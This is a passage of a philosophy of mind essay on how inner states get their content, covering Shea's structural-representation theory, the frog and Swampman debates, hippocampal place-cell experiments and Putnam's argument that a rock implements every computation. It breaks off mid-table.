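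Suppose each of the vole's four states can trigger the states next to it. When the vole is hungry, its brain runs through the possible sequences from its present state to state 2, and the vole follows the shortest. From the nest, the shortest sequence is the single step from state 1 to state 2. If that tunnel is blocked, the shortest is 1, 4, 3, 2, which takes the vole through the porch and the latrine.

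Shea's first condition is that later processing must respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles. One state triggering another qualifies, because the rest of the brain treats each such event as a single step, whichever two states are involved. The colour of the cells does not qualify, because nothing in the brain responds to it. Their position may not qualify either. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but scientists disagree about whether later processing uses this layout.

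The second condition is that the things in the world that the vehicles match, and the relation among those things, must matter to how the system performs its tasks. For example, a tunnel between two chambers matters to a vole on its way to the larder. Shea calls a structural match that meets both conditions *exploitable*.

Finally, the correspondence must help explain how the vole reaches the larder and how going there became a stable habit, and it must do so directly rather than through another correspondence. When it does, the system exploits the correspondence, and one state's setting off another represents that a tunnel joins the two chambers. The account is not circular, because Shea defines "exploitable" in terms of what processing responds to and what matters to the task, and neither presupposes representation.

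### Which rival matches drop out

Newman's theorem allows us to invent a relation on either side to suit any matching. Shea's conditions exclude such relations on both sides. An invented relation among the brain states fails because the brain does not respond to it. The relation between chambers that differ in exactly one of size and dampness is real, but it doesn't help explain how the vole gets anywhere. Shea's conditions improve on Lewis's appeal to natural relations because they specify which natural relations count for this animal and this task.

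The same reason rules out times of day as what the ring of states represents. They would be candidates again if the vole used the same ring to time its outings, but the vole would then be performing a different task.

The smells and the flow of air are harder to exclude, since they match the states as well as the chambers and tunnels do and are useful to a vole. To exclude them, Shea relies on the requirement that the explanation be direct. The smells form the right pattern only because each belongs to a chamber, and the vole gets fed by getting to a chamber. He also proposes a rough test, which is to imagine each match becoming slightly more or less exact and ask which change would make the most difference to success. If a draught blew the latrine's smell into the porch but the states still matched the right chambers, the vole would still reach its food, whereas it might not if a tunnel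 collapsed and the states did not change.

The eight matchings that preserve the ring of tunnels all meet the conditions so far. Shea chooses among them by using the information the states carry. State 1 is active when the vole is in the nest and state 2 when it is in the larder, and the vole relies on this to know where it is starting from and when it has arrived. As we saw, fixing those two leaves only one matching. Information also excludes the looser homomorphisms that send states 1 and 3 both to the nest, because state 3 correlates with the latrine. Shea says the need for information and structure to agree is an important source of determinacy in cases like this.

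Structure still contributes something that information does not. If the vole's brain acquired a new state that never responded to any place but had the right links to the other states, those links would make it represent a chamber, as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a place by its position among the other dots. A useful match could even arise by accident. Some groups of nerve cells run spontaneously through cycles, and Shea suggests that a cycle of ten stages could come to represent the ten stages in a plant's life, even though it carried no information about plants before the animal used it.

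The time one state takes to set off another might correspond to distance on several slightly different scales. Shea accepts that if these scales explain the vole's success equally well, nothing determines which one is represented.

The conditions also exclude some apparent examples of structural representation. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears a call responds to it without comparing it with the others, so the calls don't represent height. Shea takes the same view of the bee dance. A watching bee acts on one dance at a time, so it doesn't use the relations between dances, even though these mirror relations between directions. On his account, each dance has its content because of the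 information it carries.

### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make the idea that a system exploits a match more precise by arguing that how similar a representation is in structure to its target is a cause of success. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, intervening on the first and nothing else would change the second. If an experimenter distorted the links in an animal's inner map, the animal's success in finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion.

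One objection is that the change in the brain would cause the failure, and that similarity has nothing to do with it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the vehicle's structure determines how the animal acts, but success also depends on the world in which it acts. Suppose the experimenter rewires the vole's states so that they form a ring in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Hungry in its nest, the vole now tries to reach the larder through the latrine and runs into a wall. Then the experimenter fills in the tunnels and digs new ones, from nest to latrine, latrine to larder, larder to porch and porch to nest. The rewired vole now finds its food, and a normal vole gets lost. So we can predict success only from the fit between the wiring and the tunnels, not from either alone.

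They add that more similarity is not always better. A very detailed map takes more effort to build and use, and a model that copies every accident of past experience predicts the future badly.

They also use interventions to separate maps from detectors. A map would be useless if its dots no longer stood in the right relations. In a thermostat, the strip's curvature at 33 degrees is closer to its curvature at 34 than to its curvature at 17. But if we changed the strip so that this was no longer true, the thermostat would work just as well, as long as each curvature still switched the heater correctly. So the order of the curvatures, on which O'Brien's account relied, plays no part in how the thermostat works.

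Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, replies that success also depends on a fit with the world for parts that represent nothing. Thick fur, for example, helps a vole in a cold winter and harms it in a hot one, while thin fur does the reverse. Neither the fur nor the weather alone predicts how well the vole does, yet fur does not represent the weather. This seems a good objection to treating a causally relevant fit as sufficient for representation, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that the system itself operate on the vehicle, as the vole's brain does when it runs through possible routes. Their argument does establish that a match with the world can explain something that the state of the brain alone cannot.

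### Degrees of using a structure

Much therefore depends on what counts as using a structure. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga distinguishes five increasingly demanding definitions of use and finds a mechanism that meets each one.

| What the system must do | Example that meets it |
|---|---|
| Succeed by using states that match the world in structure | A cricket's cell that is on when there is ultrasound from bats and off when there is not |
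| Rely on the relations between the states as well | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Contain a part that responds to those relations | Brain cells that detect when other cells fire in step |
| Perform several kinds of operation on the states | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
| Do this when the thing represented is absent | A rat's inner map, if the rat plans routes with it |

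To show that the cricket fails the second definition, Artiga imagines a drug that changes the relation between the cell's two states. Suppose the cell normally fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and the drug makes this 100 times. As long as the cell is still on when bats are nearby, the cricket escapes as often as before, so it was not relying on the relation. The bee, by contrast, does rely on a relation, the link it learns between a colour and nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, bees there will learn to link pink with nectar, and will do badly when the paint comes off. Bees near a field of sunflowers do better, because their link corresponds to a lasting connection between yellow and food.

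The third example is a hypothesis about how the brain tracks which features belong together. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, the cells for yellow and for roundness may fire in step, and other cells may detect this. This system uses a relation between states, but for only one purpose. By contrast, an insect that has found food compares its present view with a stored one and moves to reduce the difference, which takes several kinds of calculation.

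Artiga uses these distinctions against the popular view that the clearest cases of representation are clear *because* they use a match of structure. The weaker definitions also count detectors, or pairs of connected detectors, as representations of this kind. The stronger ones come closer to the intended cases, but he suspects that the added features, not the match of structure, make those cases clear. Representing something absent, for instance, is a mark of representation whether or not structure plays a role. He also doubts that the added features naturally go together, since a simple inner clock can run for days without any signal from outside.

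He may well be right about what makes a state a representation. But he grants that structural matches help to explain success, and his argument doesn't rule out that they also help to determine what a state represents. When a vole plans a route, the links between its states lead it to one chamber rather than another, and it is hard to see how planning could work if those links matched nothing.

Shea is less worried about counting simple systems as having representations. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that Shea's conditions apply to systems too crude to have real representations, and Shea replied by comparing representation with natural selection. We can explain why dark moths are common in a forest of dark trees just by saying that birds eat the pale ones, but this is still natural selection. In the same way, a simple system may represent things even if we can explain its behaviour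 without mentioning representations. But Shea does not think that everything with a task function has representations. A frog whose brain has been disconnected can still wipe irritants from many parts of its skin, and if it does this with a collection of separate reflexes, it may have no representations.

### Fly, food or dark spot?

The standard test of whether functions fix content uses an intact frog. Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small dark moving things, such as a pellet on the end of a fine wire. Shea supposes that a cell in the frog's visual system fires when such a thing passes and makes the tongue dart towards it. Does the firing mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small dark moving thing?

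Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's mental state represents flies, small dark moving things or food. If nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, and nearly all were nutritious, then a frog that snapped at one of these kinds of thing also snapped at the other two. Selection favoured the frogs that ate, however we describe what they ate.

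Millikan can answer that although being dark and being food went together, only being food made snapping useful. The frog's stomach is the ultimate consumer, and it benefits from food whether or not the food is dark. If the dark things had been pellets, snapping would not have helped. So the cell represents food, and it misrepresents the pellet. Shea's theory gives a similar answer. Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that the theory implies the content is "nutritious flying object", because being a fly or a black dot helps to explain the frog's success only through its connection with being nutritious.

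To apply Shea's test, suppose that 100 small dark things pass the frog, 80 of them edible, and that the cell fires for nine in ten of both the edible and the inedible ones. The frog makes 90 snaps and gets 72 meals, a success rate of 80 per cent. If the cell became a perfect detector of dark things, the frog would make 100 snaps and get 80 meals, and the rate would still be 80 per cent. If it became a perfect detector of food, the frog would make 80 snaps and all of them would succeed. The match with food therefore matters most to the frog's success in feeding.

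Karen Neander disagreed in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), where she defended an informational version of teleosemantics. On this version, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A visual system responds to things that cause changes in it. An object's size, darkness and motion affect the light that reaches the eye, but its nutritional value does not. So on her view the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and is accurate about the pellet. The frog's vision has worked properly, even though the frog gets no meal.

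Neander supported this with research on toads, which snap at a strip of card moving lengthwise, like a worm, but ignore the same strip when it moves crosswise. Scientists explain how the toad's brain picks out prey in terms of size, shape and motion, and an account that mentioned only food would not explain this. She dealt with the retinal pattern by arguing that the system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. As Shea notes, Neander also gave second-order resemblance a supporting role, so that new perceptual states can have contents because of how they relate to familiar ones.

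Both sides seem to have found a real function. Selection favoured the cell for responding to dark moving things, and favoured the snap for bringing in food. Which of these gives the content depends on whether content should explain how the animal tells things apart or why its behaviour succeeds. Neander's answer suits the first purpose and Millikan's the second. Shea thinks contents need only be as definite as the behaviour they explain, and for a frog, which does nothing with its food but eat it, perhaps there is no further fact. This reply is less convincing for people. The woman who believed there was milk in the fridge was thinking about milk, not just something white, and natural selection did not give her any state for dealing with milk in fridges. A theory of this type would have to rely on what she had learned and on how her belief works with her other beliefs.

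### A creature with no past

If functions come from history, a thing without a history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call *Swampman*, walks off, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. On Millikan's theory it has no beliefs, because none of its states has ever helped it or any ancestor do anything.

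Millikan accepted this conclusion in 1984, when she considered a similar accidental double. Others defend it by pointing out that scientific findings often correct our first impressions about what belongs to a kind. A liquid could look and taste like water without being water. If beliefs turn out to be states with a certain kind of history, the copy's states, which lack that history, only resemble beliefs.

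Shea's theory leads to a less extreme conclusion, because learning and survival, and not only natural selection, can stabilise an outcome. A chance copy of the vole would represent nothing at first. But after it had reached the larder and fed a few times, getting there would be one of its task functions, and its states would begin to represent the burrow.

This doesn't remove the difficulty about the first trip. The copy's states already match the chambers, its brain already runs through routes, and the match explains why it arrives. Shea wants facts about the present, such as the links between inner states and the world, to explain why a particular action succeeds. Sánchez objects that it is hard to see how the historical and non-historical parts of the theory complement each other, and the copy's first trip makes this objection pressing. Shea could answer that the past settles which outcome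 the present facts have to explain, and that nothing yet makes reaching the larder a success for the copy rather than just something that happens to it.

One could instead base functions on how a system is organised now. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, for example, take a part's function to be its contribution to what the larger mechanism can do. The copy's inner map would then have a function at once. But a heart's noise also contributes to something, such as a doctor's diagnosis, so a theory that ignores history needs another way to determine which capacities matter. I think it is worth accepting the historical view's odd verdict about a creature that will never exist to have a clear standard of failure for the many that do. The verdict is much harder to accept about a person than about a vole, perhaps because we imagine Swampman as conscious, but Shea does not claim that his theory covers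 conscious thoughts.

### Does content come too late?

Bernache's main objection is that if use fixes content, content can't explain use. On informational theories, a state gets its content from its causes, which leaves it unclear why its effects should suit that content. Theories based on use avoid this problem by deriving a state's content from its effects. But then, he argues, the state must already have those effects in the brain before it represents anything. Its content would be *epiphenomenal*, a by-product that makes no difference to the process that produces it. He applies this objection to Millikan, to Shea, and to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski.

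The argument is strongest for the first uses of a state. When the young vole first finds the larder, its states do not yet represent the chambers, so we can't explain its arrival by what they represent. Robert Cummins and his colleagues raised a related worry in 2006. A learning brain corrects its early responses to its own inner patterns. If those patterns had no content until learning ended, it is unclear why the early responses were mistakes. Bernache thinks this does not prove that the patterns already had content, because we may count a response as an error just by comparing it with what the animal is supposed to be able to do.

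For later uses, the order of events is less of a problem. A path across a field exists only because people have walked there, but it still explains why the next walker goes that way. Similarly, the vole's states already have content from past trips before today's trip begins. Bernache would reply that today's trip runs on the same physical processes whether or not we attribute content to the states. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, makes a similar complaint about Shea, that the physical vehicles are the causes and that he presupposes that their contents are real.

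This is true of each step inside the brain. One state causes another through its chemistry and connections, and what it represents has no additional effect. However, these steps alone do not explain why the vole reaches the larder, since a vole with the same brain in a different burrow would not. Nor do they explain why the vole came to rely on these states, which it did because relying on them led it to food. Both explanations depend on the match between the states and the burrow. That match existed before the vole learned to use it, so it can help explain the learning.

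On Shea's theory, representing the burrow just is having a match that explains the vole's success in this way. If that is correct, Bernache's word "by-product" is misleading, because content is not a further effect of the process. He can still say that the match, the brain processes and the history explain everything, and that calling the states representations adds nothing. Egan holds a view of this kind, and Shea answers that we need the notion of representation to understand why some of the outcomes an animal produces count as successes.

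## What the hippocampus shows about which structure the brain uses

If Shea is right, there is a fact about which match a brain relies on, and experiments could discover it. The vole and its four brain states are invented, so nobody can check them. But for more than fifty years neuroscientists have recorded from single cells in animals finding their way around, and they can now make chosen cells fire and watch what the animal does.

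### Cells that fire in particular places

The relevant cells are in two neighboring parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. Damage to the hippocampus makes it harder for both rats and people to navigate to hidden goals, according to *Rescaling of Distance Judgments With Geometric and Contextual Changes*. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. These are *place cells*, and the part where a cell fires is its *place field*. *Grid cells*, in the entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think both types of cell contribute to a *cognitive map*, an inner representation of space that lets an animal navigate flexibly. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed this idea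 in the 1940s.

If two place cells have overlapping fields, both fire when the rat is in the overlap, while cells with distant fields seldom fire together. So the relation of firing together among cells matches the relation of nearness among places. This is a second-order isomorphism like the one Shepard and Chipman looked for.

On its own, the match is weak evidence that the brain uses this structure. Firing together is a real relation, unlike those we can invent by Newman's theorem, but the match follows automatically once each cell has a patch of its own. Suppose the lamps in an office corridor come on when someone walks beneath them. Neighbouring lamps tend to be lit together, so the lamps match the layout of the corridor, even if nothing in the building uses that match. Firing together also matches similarity among the views and smells that a rat meets, because neighbouring places tend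 to look and smell alike.

The firing of a single grid cell is an even worse guide to which place is represented, because it fits every point of the cell's lattice equally well. A perfect lattice matches itself exactly if we slide it along by one spacing or turn it 60 degrees about one of its points. An endless lattice therefore has infinitely many automorphisms, compared with eight for the vole's ring.

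Brecht, Ray and colleagues (2014) propose a more literal match in *An isomorphic mapping hypothesis of the grid representation*. They suggest that patches of cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex are laid out as small maps of the floor, with about half a millimetre of cortex for each metre of floor. On Shea's conditions, the cells' positions would count as part of the representation only if later processing responded to them. But the hypothesis also includes excitation between neighbouring grid cells, and the brain does respond to that relation.

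### Distances or connections

If the brain does use the match between cells and places, it might rely on distances and angles, as with a street map, or just on the order of places and how they connect, as with a map of the Underground. Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank (2014), in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the shape of a track rats were running on.

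The track was U-shaped and four metres long, and each arm could fold from a straight runway into a zigzag. Folding an arm moves its segments to new positions in the room but leaves their order unchanged. The researchers recorded from 557 cells in three rats. When the track changed shape, fields on the moving segments moved with them. When the researchers plotted a cell's firing against position in the room, it was less similar between two shapes the more those shapes differed. When they plotted it against position along the track, the similarity stayed high. Cells with fields on the part of the track that never moved were stable on both measures, so the cells on the moving parts were not simply erratic.

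Folding an arm does not change its length, so a rat that only tracked how far it had run from the last food well would produce the same result. The researchers therefore built a second track with a three-segment detour, which they moved from one side of the U to the other between sessions. This changed the distances along the track but not the order of places. They recorded from 114 cells in two rats. The fields stretched where a detour appeared and shrank where one had gone, rather than following the detour to its new side or staying at a fixed distance from the ends. The correlations were lower than on the first track, perhaps because the change was sudden, so this evidence is weaker, but it still counts against the idea that the cells measure distance.

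Dabaghian and colleagues conclude that the hippocampal map is more like a subway map than a street map. They point out, and Shea would agree, that downstream cells receive information about the room only through the timing of spikes. If two place fields stretch but still overlap, their cells still fire together, so downstream cells may not register the stretch.

The conclusion is less certain away from tracks. A rat on a track can only go forwards or back, so the angle between two arms doesn't affect whether it gets its food. If content depends on what helps the animal succeed, we would expect order to matter in this task and angles not to. A rat cutting across open ground needs a direction, which it can't get from order alone. The study also measured only what stays constant in the cells' firing, not what the rest of the brain does with it.

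Grid cells are the obvious candidate for a record of distance. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023), in *Are grid cells used for navigation*, contrast the common view that the cells' lattice gives the brain a global metric for space with the idea that the metrics are only local. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, reviews evidence from larger and more complicated spaces than the small boxes of most experiments. She concludes that the map is a mosaic of fragments at several scales, some more metric than others and sometimes lying on top of each other. Such a mosaic can still match the world in structure, but we would have to ask what each fragment matches.

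Ekstrom, Harootonian and Huffman (2020) also object, in *Grid coding, spatial representation, and navigation*, to the assumption that the pattern of activity in grid cells, the mental representation of space and the way people navigate must all share one structure. They think people find their way by a wide variety of strategies, only some of which involve distances. This seems right as a warning. Even if the cells form a perfect lattice, a person's idea of her town need not be laid out on one, and whether she uses the lattice may depend on what she is trying to do.

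An experiment in animals gives direct evidence of such variation. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, researchers used light to silence cells in the CA1 region of the hippocampus while animals were choosing where to go. The animals needed the activity of these cells to find a place by its position in the surroundings, but not to find it by its direction from themselves.

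### The same structure in different rooms

When a rat moves to a different enclosure, its place cells *remap*. A cell that fired in one corner may now fire in the middle, or not at all, and two cells that fired near each other may now fire far apart. But grid cells with the same spacing that fire next to each other in one enclosure do so in all of them. If remapping is random, place cells carry no knowledge of structure from one enclosure to the next.

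Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built a neural network whose behaviour suggested otherwise. The network moves step by step around a set of connected points. At each point it receives an observation, such as a banana, and has to predict what it will meet after its next step. A learner that knows nothing about how the points are arranged must try every link, but one that knows that going south, east, north and then west leads back to the start can predict what lies along a link it has never used. In one example, a learner with this kind of knowledge can work out all 42 links from 18 steps that visit every point.

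Some of the network's units track an abstract position, which changes with each step according to rules that the network learns slowly over many environments. Other units pair that position with what the network observed there, and the network quickly stores these pairings as memories. After training on spatial layouts, many of the position units fired in lattices, like grid cells, although nobody had built this pattern into the network. The pairing units fired in single patches, like place cells, and remapped between environments.

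In this model, a place cell fires only where its input from the grid cells and its input from the senses coincide. When the sights change, its firing location may move, but only to where the same grid cells are active. The researchers tested this prediction on existing recordings from seven rats in two enclosures with different cues, and from four mice in a real enclosure and a virtual one. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired at the centre of the place field in each environment, then checked whether the two measurements were correlated across pairs. Under their stricter criteria, the correlation was 0.32 in the rats (115 pairs) and 0.27 in the mice (64 pairs). Random remapping would seldom produce correlations that high.

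The correlations are small, with the first measurement accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the second. But the correlation for the network's own units was also small, at 0.31. Correlations should be weak if each place cell receives input from several grids with different spacings, so the result fits the model well. A second, independent test gave a significant result in the rats but only a trend in the mice.

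If the model is correct, the brain keeps and reuses a structure, which is more than a casual match like that of the corridor lamps. But the brain uses the same structure in every enclosure, so the structure cannot make the rat's state concern this enclosure rather than the last one. The memories that tie abstract positions to particular sights do that. Likewise, something other than structure had to tie the vole's state 1 to the nest.

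The structure can also be non-spatial. The network learned family trees, so when told that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it could name Fran as Bob's niece. It was also given a task from an earlier experiment in which mice ran laps of a track and got a reward on every fourth lap. Some cells in the mice's hippocampus fired at a particular spot, but only on one lap, such as the second. When the surroundings changed, these cells tended to fire at a new spot but on the same lap, and the network's units did the same.

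### Making place cells fire

To show that an animal goes somewhere because of what its place cells are doing, researchers have to change the cells' firing, not just record it, and keep everything else the same, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test for the causal role of similarity requires.

De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, did this with sleeping mice. When a mouse is awake, its place cells fire where it is, so researchers can't separate the effect of the firing from that of the surrounding sights and smells. The cells also fire during sleep, when the mouse isn't in their place fields. For an hour while each mouse slept, every spike from one chosen place cell triggered a brief electrical pulse to a bundle of nerve fibres whose stimulation mice find rewarding. When the mice woke, they went more or less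 straight to that cell's place field and spent four to five times as long there as before. Pulses to the same bundle that the mice did not find rewarding did not have this effect.

This group had only five mice, and the researchers neither assigned them at random nor analysed the data blind. The reported probability of 0.043 is an approximation. If all five animals change in the same direction, an exact two-sided test gives about 0.06. The effect is probably real, because it was large and five more mice showed a similar one when the pairing took place while they were awake. Its meaning is less certain, because the pulses probably rewarded the firing of every cell in the brain that tends to be active along with the chosen one, as Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*.

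Their own experiment activated cells more selectively. They trained mice to run on a wheel through a two-metre virtual corridor projected onto a dome around them. A mouse got sugar water if it stopped for three seconds and licked at least three times between 160 and 178.6 cm, and it failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere. The researchers recorded about 600 cells in each session and identified two groups, one with fields in the reward zone and one with fields near the start. Each time the mouse reached 105 cm, they used light to activate one of these groups for a second.

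| Cells activated at 105 cm | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | Licked more, 55 cm too early |
| Start-zone place cells | Licked no more there, but more often ran on past the reward zone |
| Cells without place fields | No detectable change in licking or in running past the zone |

The first result comes from 12 sessions with 8 mice. On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded, and the mice licked more when more of these cells responded. The light activated more cells without place fields than reward-zone cells, so general excitement does not explain the difference. A few cells in the hippocampus may respond to reward wherever it is, but the researchers estimate that the light activated only one or two of these.

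This is the kind of mistake that a theory of content has to explain, and the experimenters could produce it at will. The mouse licked as if it were in the reward zone, and sometimes lost its sugar water as a result. If the cells represent the reward zone, we can explain the mistake by saying that the mouse took itself to be there.

This does not yet show that the mouse was using a map, because cells that merely detect the reward zone and trigger licking would have the same effect. The start-zone cells are more informative. If activating them moved the mouse's estimate of its position back to about 35 cm, the middle of the start zone, the mouse would expect the reward zone about 70 cm too late, beyond the end of the corridor, and so would run past the real one. That requires the brain to keep track of how far one place is from another, or at least how much of the corridor lies between them.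 Robinson and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for some trials and some mice, in which the sights along the corridor did not fully correct the estimate.

The evidence modestly favours the view that stimulation shifted the mice's estimate of their position. Start-zone cells are normally active while a mouse is running fast and not licking, so stimulating them might instead have just triggered running. But the mice's average speed at the stimulation point did not detectably change, and the overshoot came after the light had gone off. One limitation is that the finding that mice licked less in the reward zone on trials when they overshot rests on six sessions with four mice.

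Activating place cells also suppressed other place cells that would normally have been active at that point, whereas activating cells without fields did not. So the light seems to have replaced one represented position with another, which is some evidence that the network's states function as competing positions and not as combinations of independent cells.

Trouche, van de Ven and colleagues, in *Recoding a cocaine-place memory engram to a neutral engram in the hippocampus*, intervened in the opposite direction. Mice that have received cocaine in an enclosure keep preferring that enclosure for a long time. When the researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that were active there, previously quiet cells took over encoding the same space, and the preference disappeared. The enclosure had not changed, and the new cells could presumably match its layout as well as the old ones did. The mice's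 behaviour depended on which set of cells was active, and so on what each set had become linked with. Comparing the cells' structure with the enclosure's could not have revealed this.

### Firing for somewhere else

If place cells form a map that an animal can consult, the animal should be able to activate the cells for a place while it is somewhere else. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) rewarded six rats for doing this. Each rat first explored a maze with two arms while a computer learned which patterns of firing went with which positions. Then the rat had to stay at a central port, where it could not see the ends of the arms. Whenever the computer detected the pattern for the end of a target arm, it sounded a tone, and the rat could collect a reward at the port.

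All six rats learned to do it, though some were much more consistent than others. The target pattern was about twice as common as in earlier sessions in which the computer rewarded them for turning their heads. The pattern for the nearer end of the same arm did not become more common, so the rats were not just producing more patterns for distant places in general. Since the rat stayed where it was, the firing cannot have been signalling its present location. The firing therefore meets Artiga's condition for the clearest cases of representation, which is that the system can use the state when the thing it stands for is absent.

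However, the rats seldom activated the places in the maze in order. Between 65 and 75 per cent of the patterns that earned a tone covered only the target or jumped to it from the rat's own position, and only 1 to 4 per cent moved along the arm as a rat would. This shows that a rat can activate a distant place without using the connections between places. It does not show that rats can't plan a route, because the task didn't require one.

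Evidence on planning comes from *replay*, short bursts in which place cells fire in the order of a path while the animal rests. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes a study in an open arena in which these sequences predicted where rats would go next. In another study, which compared the sequences with both past and future choices, they did not predict the next choice, but tended to show places that had been rewarding before or that the rat had not visited lately. The imaginary vole ran through its states and then took the shortest path. It is still unclear whether real rats do this or mostly use replay to keep their memories in order. The answer matters to Shea's theory because running through the sequence would make it plain that the brain uses the structure.

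Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, gave rats more control. The rats first ran to a series of goals in a virtual arena while a computer program was trained to work out their position from their place cells. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill from the arena. In one task, the rat moved through the arena to whatever position the program read from its cells. Three rats reached goals in about 15 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds when running, and in 10 of 161 trials they did so without moving the treadmill. A fourth rat failed. In the second task, the rat stayed at the centre and the program moved an object to the position it read from the rat's cells. The rats steered the object to a goal and held it there, sometimes for minutes.

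So a pattern that occurred at a certain corner while the rat was running could send either the rat or an object to that corner. The position was the same in all three cases, but the pattern's subject seems to have changed from where the rat is to where it is going or where an object should be. In Cummins's terms, the content could be the same while the target differed.

### A place, a route, a memory or a sight

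These experiments can show which correspondence guides behaviour. When light activates the cells for the reward zone, the mouse behaves as it does in the reward zone, not as it does at the start. This result rules out the invented relations that Newman's theorem supplies and most scrambled ways of matching cells with places.

But they don't show that the content is a place. The mouse in the virtual corridor is running on a polystyrene wheel. At 160 cm it sees a certain pattern on the dome, has turned the wheel a certain distance, and is at the point where it usually gets sugar water. A mouse that licks too early might be representing a position, that pattern, the stage it has reached in its run, or the last time it drank. Activating the cells would produce the same licking whichever of these the mouse was representing.

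The cells also aren't inherently tied to places. Researchers have given single CA1 cells new fields by making them fire for about a second. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*, this produced a place field in 11 of 44 cells in stationary animals, compared with 2 of 80 when the animals only heard a sound. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, a single stimulation gave cells a lasting response to an odour. *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* sets out a rival theory, in which place cells are memories arranged in a grid and grid cells aren't spatial. The theory accounts for many of the same recordings, but it needs grid cells to encode particular non-spatial features, which experimenters haven't yet found.

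Researchers could narrow this down by moving the patterns along the virtual corridor while leaving the reward where it was, to see whether the activated cells made the mouse act on the sights or on the distance. Shea's test would favour whichever made more difference to getting the sugar water. None of the experiments described here has altered the relations among place cells while leaving each cell's own field alone, which would be the most direct way to test whether the brain uses the structure as well as the individual matches.

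The experiments with decoders raise a different difficulty. Lai and colleagues used a program trained on positions to turn firing into movement. If the same cells also carried information about the rat's speed, or the time since its last reward, the researchers could have trained a program on that instead, and the same firing would have had quite different results. The rat's brain must also read the cells in one way rather than another, but we can't inspect it to see what it was trained on.

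## Putnam's argument that everything implements every computation, and Chalmers's reply

The researchers who decoded rats' place cells chose what information their program would extract from the cells' firing. Anyone who describes a brain as a computer seems to have a similar choice, because the description pairs the brain's physical states with the states of an abstract machine. If any pairing counts, a brain performs every computation, and so does a rock. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that everything does implement every computation.

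### The simple mapping account

According to the *computational theory of mind*, thinking is a kind of computing. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, distinguishes a strong claim from a modest one. The strong claim is that anything that performs the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. The modest claim is that the brain's computations explain human abilities such as recognising a face. Sprevak thinks the strong claim has become less prominent but cognitive science still depends on the modest one.

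Neither claim means much until we know what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The usual first answer, the *simple mapping account*, is that matching the system's states with the machine's is enough. Let *M* be a finite-state automaton without inputs. A physical system implements *M* during some period if there is a function *f* from its physical states to *M*'s formal states such that, for every physical state *p* that the system passes through,

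if *M*'s rules take *f*(*p*) to B, the system goes from *p* to some state *q* with *f*(*q*) = B.

The function may map many physical states to one formal state. This is reasonable, since we want to count a traffic light as red every time its red lamp is on, even though the lamp is never in quite the same physical condition twice.

Sprevak finds the account attractive because it is clear and doesn't mention minds. Whether a mapping exists doesn't depend on anyone looking for it, so we can use the account in a theory of mind without presupposing what we want to explain.

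### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam had helped found *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what it is made of. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he turned against the computational version of this view, offering a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that the rest of the world can affect.

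Light and gravity from outside keep altering a rock slightly, even when it looks unchanged. Putnam argued that some of these influences come from natural clocks, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers points out that the influences could conceivably cancel out, but he accepts Putnam's principle for the sake of argument.

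Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and its rules take A to B and B to A. Between 12:00 and 12:07 it should run through ABABABA. Let *s*₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to *s*₇. The rock never repeats a total state, so no total state belongs to two of these sets.

Putnam then groups the collections into two larger physical states. The rock is in state *a* when it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* when it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The function *f* takes *a* to A and *b* to B.

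| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
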